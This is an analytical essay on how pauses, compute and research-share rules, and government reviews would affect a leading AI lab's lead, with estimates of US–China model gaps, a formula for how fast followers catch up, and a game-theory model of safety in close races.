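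Until the dangerous stage arrives, a company saving its lead will behave much like one that never intends to spend it. But the companies' leaders now say a dangerous stage has begun. In September Amodei called for slower capability improvements so that risk prevention could keep up, and in November he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He wants pacing rather than a pause, which he still considers infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years, far more than the American lead.

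If the charitable reading is right, leading companies should soon start to delay development, and not only releases, before an accident forces them to. The delays should be longer when the lead is longer. The companies should also visibly move staff and computing power into safety research. A company that expects to do so could already publish the share it now devotes to safety and its plan for increasing it. So far, most holds have been short or have delayed only releases, and the 2022 hold on Claude ended when rivals caught up.

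A company whose models do much of its research could hold back a great deal and still improve faster than it did a year earlier, so its speed of progress alone doesn't show whether it has used its lead for safety. Outsiders would also need to know which training runs it could have started but didn't, and how much computing power it moved elsewhere. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to providing this kind of evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, explaining that it could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason for a company that wants to protect its lead, but the redactions make it harder for outsiders to check what the lead is for. In September, Anthropic offered outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), which could help if they may publish how much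 the company slowed down, even where they cannot publish how.

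## Which slowdown measures bind the leader most

So far the leading companies have mostly decided for themselves how much to slow down. If a law or an agreement slows them instead, how much of its lead the leader loses depends on the form of the measure. Two measures that delay the frontier by the same number of months can reduce the lead by very different amounts.

Suppose all developers normally advance at the same speed and followers learn nothing from the leader. The lead is g months, and the measure lasts T months.

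- If the leader alone halts, its lead falls to g − T.
- If the leader alone slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, it loses (1 − s)T months of progress, and its lead falls to g − (1 − s)T.
- If everyone slows to the fraction s, the capability gap stays the same but takes longer to cross, so the lead lengthens to g/s.

With a six-month lead, a six-month measure and half speed, the results are:

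| Measure | Formula | Lead after 6 months | Global frontier delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone halts | g − T | 0 months | 6 months |
| Leader alone at half speed | g − (1 − s)T | 3 months | 3 months |
| Everyone at half speed | g/s, once the slowdown has lasted that long | 9 months, on the way to 12 | 3 months |

The lead in the last row is only nine months because the follower has just reached the point where the leader stood three months before the slowdown began. The lead grows to twelve months if the slowdown lasts a year, then shrinks back to six once everyone speeds up again. While the slowdown lasts, though, the leader does have the extra time, because if it stopped, a half-speed rival would need twelve months to draw level.

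A three-month delay to the frontier halves the leader's lead if only the leader is slowed, but leaves the lead unchanged if every developer is slowed.

### A ceiling at today's best capability

A ceiling set at the best capability reached so far applies to every developer, but at first it stops only the leader. A follower continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, so the lead shrinks as fast as it would if the leader had halted alone.

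A halt by the leader alone and a ceiling at the leader's current level have different effects if they outlast the lead. A leader with a six-month lead that halted alone for nine months would end up three months behind, and frontier progress would be delayed by six months. Under a nine-month ceiling, the follower would also have to stop for the last three months, so the two would finish level and frontier progress would be delayed by nine months.

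The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published the week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, and a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected that the proposal mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up.

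Later events partly support this objection. Willison (2024) noted that no other company matched GPT-4 for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 overtook it in March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing models' answers. A six-month ceiling would have expired in September 2023, before any rival had reached it. By simple arithmetic, OpenAI could have lost half of its roughly twelve-month lead.

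The actual loss would probably have been smaller. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", Gizmodo reported. A training ban has little effect on a company while it has no such training planned. The signatories had also said that they did not want to stop AI development in general, and OpenAI could have continued its research on smaller models.

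The ceiling might also have restricted some followers. It applied to training, so a rival would have had to postpone any run meant to beat GPT-4, even if its existing models were much weaker. It is hard to know how many runs this would have affected, partly because the letter does not define "more powerful". Nobody tested this in practice. By September, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was placing his hopes for "slowing down" AI in an upcoming British government summit.

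### Thresholds in law

Legislators have so far imposed duties on developers without limiting their speed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

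Fixed thresholds do little to reduce the leader's lead, because followers cross them too. Suppose complying delays each developer once, by two weeks. A six-month lead drops to five and a half months when the leader crosses the threshold, then returns to six months when the follower crosses it and is delayed too.

A follower that reaches the same capability with less computing power, perhaps by training on the leader's outputs, may stay below a compute threshold for longer. A well-funded start-up that sells nothing is exempt from California's heavier duties, however large its models are.

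President Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks rather than a fixed compute or revenue threshold.

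In August, officials showed companies a framework for these reviews. Curi and Caputo reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out. It also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the order was meant for a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, not minor updates.

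A threshold defined by the state of the art rises whenever the leader advances. A follower that stays six months behind might therefore never have to submit a model, even though its models could, six months later, do everything that caused concern when the leader's were reviewed. Officials may apply the framework more broadly. They have not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that they had still not published the framework.

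The review affects developers very unevenly, but it mainly delays releases. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days for the review. According to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he did not want anything to hinder the American lead. Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because AI labs could now comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

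The government had also shown that it could act without a company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, about 20 government-approved organisations could use the model at first. OpenAI received permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary only in name.

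These restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies competing for first place. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up, also released updated models in the week that GPT-5.6 became widely available. But Anthropic and OpenAI lost only some weeks of sales and did not have to stop training, so the restrictions probably reduced their lead in capability very little.

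The August framework could slow development itself because it requires a company to limit its own employees' access to a model during the review, and they may need that model for their research. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one does, a month without it would set the company back about five days. The delay could be shorter, since officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, and it would be longer if each new model sped up research by more.

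Opinions differ on who gains from the exclusion of open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models are very often Chinese, and another expert thought the framework could give Chinese companies a boost. But smaller American labs worry that customers would prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). If so, the leaders would lose a few days of research to the review but strengthen their market position.

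Other voluntary arrangements cover more developers. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to government tests before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In September, six American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports no means of enforcing it. Neither arrangement limits how fast a company may develop AI.

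A pledge by a single company is the narrowest measure, and it delays the frontier only if that company is in the lead. If a follower stops, the leader gets further ahead. When Anthropic first promised to pause, in 2023, OpenAI still had the best model, so a pause by Anthropic then would probably have served mainly to lengthen OpenAI's lead.

### Four ways to pace American companies

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* went further than these laws, setting out four options for slowing frontier development by law. All four would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The group argues that China would slow down as well, because its companies would have less to copy or steal, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close. The options differ in which American companies they would affect most.

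The simplest measure is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by allowing companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers. The leader would lose as many months as its American rivals and keep its lead over them. The financial cost would be highest for a company with many chips and few customers, because much of its hardware would sit idle. That company is more likely to be a follower than the leader. The group sees the pause as a stopgap. Companies could prepare for it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

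A second option is to set minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70 percent to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. If the leader has 10 units of computing power and uses 60 percent for capability research, while a larger rival has 20 units and uses 25 percent, the leader has 6 units for this research and the rival has 5. Under the rule, the leader would have at most half a unit and the rival at most one. The rule is therefore hardest on a company that leads because it puts an unusually large share of its computing power into capability research. A company that leads because it owns the most chips could extend its lead.

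Companies would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. The group wants this because regulators cannot easily tell safety research from capability research, and a company has little reason to disguise capability work as safety work if its competitors will see the results. Publication probably disadvantages the leader most, since it has the most to reveal. Companies could withhold some code, such as any that would reveal a model's design. The safety share could start at 5 percent while regulators worked out the details.

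Of the slowdown measures, the leader would lose the most from a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The rule removes the leader's advantage of having the best AI research assistants. If a follower can rent the leader's older models, both companies do their research with the same ones. The loss also grows with the amount of research that AI does, so the rule would hardly affect a follower that has automated less of its research. The group expects the rule to slow progress less at low capability levels than at high ones.

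Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for AI research. The group likes this because society would have more time to adapt. But a Chinese company with access to a newly released American model could use it for AI research months before the company that built it could. The United States would have to restrict foreign access to prevent this.

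The fourth option is a limit on risk, which the group considers the best option if the government can carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit of, for example, 1 percent a month. More capable systems are generally more dangerous, so the leader would usually reach the limit first. It could then make its systems safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. A reckless follower might have to slow down before a careful leader did. None of the other three options rewards caution in this way.

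However, the limit would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The Trump administration's long dispute with Anthropic makes the second risk more than theoretical. The group considers shares of computing power safer from both risks, because an auditor can check them against a fixed number.

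### Days or months

Most of the safety rules that American legislatures have debated would cost much less than any of these options. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) estimated the cost of SB 53, a similar bill in New York and a proposed federal law. These mainly require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report what they find.

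Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add a tenth of a percent at most. People who worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested about 1 percent in total. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the requirements he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

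Alexander put American computing power at about ten times China's and valued that advantage at one to two years. If safety rules make training 2 percent more expensive, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost shortens that lead by a little less than 1 percent, or three to six days. A 1 percent cost shortens it by two or three days.

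The estimate is rough, and its least certain part is the 1 percent figure, which comes from informal conversations. Alexander considered that the true figure might be 10 percent, which would mean a loss of two to four weeks by the same conversion. He also considered a case in which ten such measures together doubled the cost of training. The American advantage would then fall from tenfold to fivefold, a loss of roughly four to seven months.

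Expressing the cost as a share of the training budget can also hide delays. A company that has to wait a month for test results before it can continue training loses a month, however much the training costs. The tenfold advantage exists only between the countries. Two American companies may have similar amounts of computing power, so a rule that covered just one of them could matter more than you would expect from his figures.

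Still, Alexander's estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor for disclosure and testing laws to decide the race with China. These laws might even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. Alexander was more worried about rules such as Colorado's AI Act, which burden the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI and barely affect the companies that train it. He thought China was most likely to win in practical applications.

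He was also more worried about chips. Citing calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, he wrote that selling advanced American chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold, from between tenfold and thirtyfold. By his conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would equal about 8 to 17 months, roughly 160 times the effect of a 1 percent rise in training costs.

Alexander's estimate does not cover the AI Futures Project's options, because he assumed that nearly everyone who wanted a pause wanted one that included China. Gan assumes that a lab normally spends half of its computing power on capability research, so a limit of 5 percent would be a tenfold cut. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5 percent would, so the effective cut would be fivefold. If Chinese companies kept their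 research shares unchanged, a tenfold American advantage in research computing would then fall to about twofold while the rule lasted, which is roughly what Alexander feared from chip sales.

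## How large today's leads are and how fast a follower catches up

How much the leader loses in a slowdown depends on the size of its lead and how fast its rivals would catch up if it stopped. Among the top American companies, the lead is now only weeks. The best Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind, depending on who measures and how.

### Between the American companies

GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 held first place for just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in early 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks.

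A model's time in first place is only a rough guide to its developer's lead. Some models lost the top spot to a newer one from the same company, as o3 did to o3-pro, so companies stay ahead for longer than models do. But when a rival takes over after seven weeks, its new model matches the old leader at most seven weeks late. OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic with GPT-6 Astra in September, but by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in a comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

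In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company uses two to nine months of its lead to work on alignment. At present it would have very little lead to use, unless its unreleased models are well ahead of everyone else's.

### Between the United States and China

The gap between the countries is wider. Many measurements of it compare closed models with open-weight ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons largely overlap.

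Raschka, an AI researcher, compares the day a developer published a model's weights with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of it for hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete.

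The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests models and estimates one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. It then checks when American models had the same ability as a follower's model.

| Measured by | Follower | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|
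| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, by task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese), hacking ability only | 6 to 7 months |
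| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, simply because 29 days had passed. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so a figure from launch day shows the follower at its best. (Moonshot had already released the model without its weights on 23 October, The Next Web reported. Counted from then, the lag at launch was only 52 days.)

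The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance, estimated a lag of eight months. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

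Z.ai rated the coding of its GLM-5.2 model above that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, and followers seem to gain more from this than leaders do. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private tests are probably the better guide. A developer rating its own product has a more direct interest in the result than CAISI, which belongs to a government that wants to be ahead of China, or Mozilla, which campaigns for open source and whose estimate is among the shortest.

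### Turning a gap into months

Even with a single index, the measured lag depends on how you count. As scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models in steps, and a follower's score rarely matches any earlier leader's exactly. You can count from the earlier leading model that scored just above the follower, which makes the lag look short, or from the one just below, which makes it look long. You can instead draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores.

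The choice of method can change the estimated lag by several months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, which falls between the 150.0 OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored more than eight months earlier and the 153.5 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, drawn as a smooth line, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Kimi K2.6 was between six and seven months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week. Epoch's average gap of 8 points for open-weight models would also be about seven months instead of four.

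It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But in June Anthropic estimated a doubling time of roughly four months for AI in general. At that rate, closed models would be improving almost as fast as open ones.

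### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare public models only. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The correction is simple if you know how long each side holds its models back:

lead = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a comparable model as soon as it is finished. If the Chinese release comes three months after the American one, the American company's lead is five months. If both companies wait two months before releasing, the lead is three months, the same as the gap between releases.

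Accounting for unreleased models can greatly change the estimate of a company's lead. For the seven months that OpenAI held GPT-4 back, public rankings left out most of the company's progress. Companies rarely publish when they finish training, so outsiders usually have to guess. The error also changes over time, because a company's public lead shrinks while it holds back a powerful model, although its real lead does not, and then appears to jump when it releases the model.

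This hidden part of the lead may matter most in the dispute over slowdowns, because a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it.

### The gap in computing power

Scott Alexander estimated in 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China. The leading American companies are closer together, and their positions are changing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If that continues for a year, Anthropic's spending will rise by a third relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this presumably pays for serving customers, so it does not measure research spending.

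A follower can reach the leader's old level with less computing power than the leader used. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored only two points higher than Kimi K2.5, but Epoch estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many. Epoch labels that estimate speculative. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5, is 86 times the Kimi K2.5 figure.

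This is roughly what you would expect if Moonshot had borrowed a lot from the leaders. But methods become more efficient for everyone, and repeating a result generally takes fewer resources than achieving it first. The figures also cover only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments.

### What followers borrow

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion of the leader's knowledge. If the leader stops, the follower's own research continues, but diffusion ends once the follower has learned everything the leader knows.

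The best-documented way for a follower to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A year earlier, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek.

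Both accusers compete with these companies, and Anthropic cited its findings as a reason for restricting chip exports to China. DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, has said that it did not deliberately train the model underlying R1 on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained some. Even if Anthropic's count of the text the companies collected is right, it doesn't measure how many months they gained from that text.

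British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 41 tasks that required exploiting a software flaw. The leading American models scored 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, The Decoder reported. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if Moonshot had learned mainly from the public versions of American models, whose safeguards block much of this work. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models. However, Kimi K3 may have had less training in hacking. CAISI also warned that its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

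Followers once learned about new methods mainly from published research, most famously the transformer. Publication may matter less now that the leading companies keep their methods secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 matched their performance 130 days later. DeepSeek probably learned a good deal just from seeing that the approach worked. It then published its own method and weights, which its American rivals could study.

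Open-weight releases are of limited use to the best Chinese developers, because the leading American open-weight model is about three months behind the leading Chinese one. The releases also leave out information a competitor would want. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

Smuggled and rented chips speed up a follower's own research. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Their think tank argues for stricter enforcement of export controls. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips and wants to sell more of them, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Renting is easier to observe than smuggling. The Financial Times reported in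 November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files would help a competitor build and run a large computing cluster, but they are not a finished model. The same kind of knowledge spreads legally when employees join or start a competitor, probably most among American companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

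### Gan's catch-up formula

None of this evidence shows what share of a follower's progress is borrowed. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a figure of 81 percent and a formula that shows why the share matters so much.

Suppose that the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month, and that diffusion closes a fraction d of the remaining capability gap, G. Then:

follower's speed = a + dG

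When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. As it shrinks, there is less left to borrow, so the follower slows down. Its speed decays at the rate d, starting from a + dG. At the moment it draws level, G is zero and its speed is just a. The catch-up time T is therefore how long the speed takes to fall from the first value to the second:

(a + dG) × e^(−dT) = a

Solving for T gives Gan's result:

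T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

For example, a follower might be six months behind, have been keeping pace with the leader, and get 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. If the leader is stopped, then after three months the follower is moving at 67 percent of its old speed and is still 3.5 months' worth of progress behind. After six months it is moving at 45 percent of its old speed and is 1.9 months' worth behind. It catches up after twelve months, by which time it is moving at 20 percent of its old speed.

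The lead itself is G / (a + dG) months, because a follower that keeps pace covers the gap at its current speed. Dividing T by the lead gives a ratio that depends only on how much the follower borrows. For two leads of the size that people have measured, the formula gives these catch-up times:

| Share of the follower's progress that is borrowed | Catch-up time with a 3-month lead | Catch-up time with a 6-month lead |
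|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 7.7 months | 15.4 months |

So the uncertainty about diffusion matters about as much as the disagreement over whether China is three or six months behind.

Gan inferred the 81 percent from two AI Futures Project figures, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months, by working out how much the follower would have to borrow for both to be true. The simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight. His full model, in which computing power grows and stronger AI speeds up research, gives 81 percent for a six-month lead, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

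Citing the 81 percent as evidence that a halted leader has a year before a follower catches up would therefore be circular, because the year is an assumption. The assumption may still be right, but it comes from a group that wants American companies to slow down, and a long catch-up time makes the group's proposals look less risky.

### How far a leader can slow down without being passed

A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose first place. If it moves at speed v, the gap changes each month by:

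v − a − dG

The gap stops changing when it reaches (v − a) / d. As long as the leader's pace, v, is at least the pace of the follower's own research, a, that value is zero or more and the follower never passes the leader. Diffusion cannot carry the follower past the leader, because once they are level there is nothing left to borrow.

Slowing down can still use up most of the time the leader could later halt without being caught. If the leader in the twelve-month example continues at half speed, the follower would catch up after a year without diffusion. With diffusion, the gap falls to 3.9 months' worth of progress after six months and eventually settles near 2.2, so the leader stays ahead indefinitely. However, the time it could stop completely before being caught shrinks from twelve months towards 6.8. A leader that only just matched the pace of the follower's own research would end up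 with almost no time to halt.

In Gan's full model, the leader can stay ahead with its capability research running at about 13 percent of full speed, because that is how fast the follower's own research runs at the same level of capability. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the leader needs only 1.7 percent of the computing power it normally uses for capability research. Capability research normally uses half of the leader's computing power, so this is about 0.86 percent of the total. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent of the total for capability research and a quarter for safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

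A leader that is overtaken could still win the race. In one of Gan's cases, the leader halts for three years and the follower passes it. The follower then has nobody to borrow from, so it slows to the pace of its own research. The leader restarts with 64 times as much computing power as it had when it stopped, and less than four months later it becomes the first to surpass top human experts in every field. This is reassuring only if the follower cannot do anything decisive with its temporary lead.

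### What would make the calibration wrong

The most questionable number in Gan's calibration is the speed of the follower's own research, which is 13 percent of the leader's. This implies that the follower does as much research as the leader could with 1.7 percent of its computing power. If China has about a tenth of America's computing power, and Chinese companies use it as well as American ones do, the follower's own research should run at about 32 percent of the leader's speed.

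Gan calculated what happens to catch-up time when the follower does more of its own research and borrows less, while remaining six months behind:

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress that is borrowed | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% (equal computing power) | None | 4.4 months |

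A figure of 32 percent would put the catch-up time between eight and nine months, which is still longer than the lead. The tenfold estimate compares whole countries, and the ratio between their top companies could be quite different. But that estimate is the only one of these inputs that people have tried to measure, and it suggests that twelve months is too long a catch-up time.

Better ideas can speed up a follower just as more chips can. Because progress grows with the square root of computing power, making researchers about 40 percent more productive helps a follower as much as doubling its computing power. DeepSeek's quick reproduction of reasoning models suggests that the best Chinese teams can do a good deal of their own research.

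In the last row of the table, the catch-up time is shorter than the lead because computing power keeps growing. A follower with as much computing power as the leader has today can repeat the leader's last six months of work faster than the leader did it. This row is probably the closest to the race between the top American companies. With a two-month lead, the same formula gives a catch-up time of about 1.8 months. If an American company stopped alone, its rivals would catch up in slightly less time than the length of its lead, and sooner still if they could borrow from its work.

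Gan's equation also includes only one leader for a follower to learn from. If Anthropic halted alone, a Chinese company could keep learning from OpenAI and Google, so diffusion would not fade as the company approached Anthropic's level. The twelve-month figure is more plausible for a halt that binds all the leading American companies.

The equation also treats diffusion as slow and steady. Theft of a finished model could close the whole gap in a day if the follower had the chips to run it. But diffusion might weaken sooner than Gan assumes if the last part of the leader's knowledge is the hardest to copy, for example because it lies in the experience of its staff. A halted leader would then keep its lead longer than the formula suggests.

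No leader has halted for long enough to test any of this. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 was too short and covered only some of its training. GPT-4 is perhaps the closest to a test, because OpenAI did not start training a successor straight away. Rivals matched it about 19 months after its training ended, but this isn't a good check on the formula because nobody knows how far behind they were at the start of that period.

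## Whether a closer race makes developers less careful

A leading developer that loses three months of its lead has three months less for safety work. With a rival close behind, it may also test less and train faster in the time it has left. The rival may do the same because it now has a chance of winning. If so, an uneven slowdown harms safety more than the loss of three months alone would.

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety commitments depend on what their competitors do, which suggests that a closer race could make developers less careful. Most of the other evidence comes from game-theoretic models, which have produced conflicting results on whether closing the gap makes a race more dangerous.

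### A rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument, using a model in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

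A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

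s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e

If the gap D is larger than the enmity e, the leader takes every precaution and still wins. If D is smaller, the leader's safety is proportional to the gap. With maximum enmity, a gap of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, and halving the gap raises that chance to 75 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, halving the same gap raises the chance from zero to 50 percent.

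One unit of capability here is the amount a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions delay a developer by three months, then even with maximum enmity, a leader eight months ahead would start dropping them only if it lost more than five months of its lead.

More teams make the race closer. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, going from two teams to five narrows the average gap between the top two from a third to a sixth and raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 83 percent. With two teams, lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces that probability to 42 percent.

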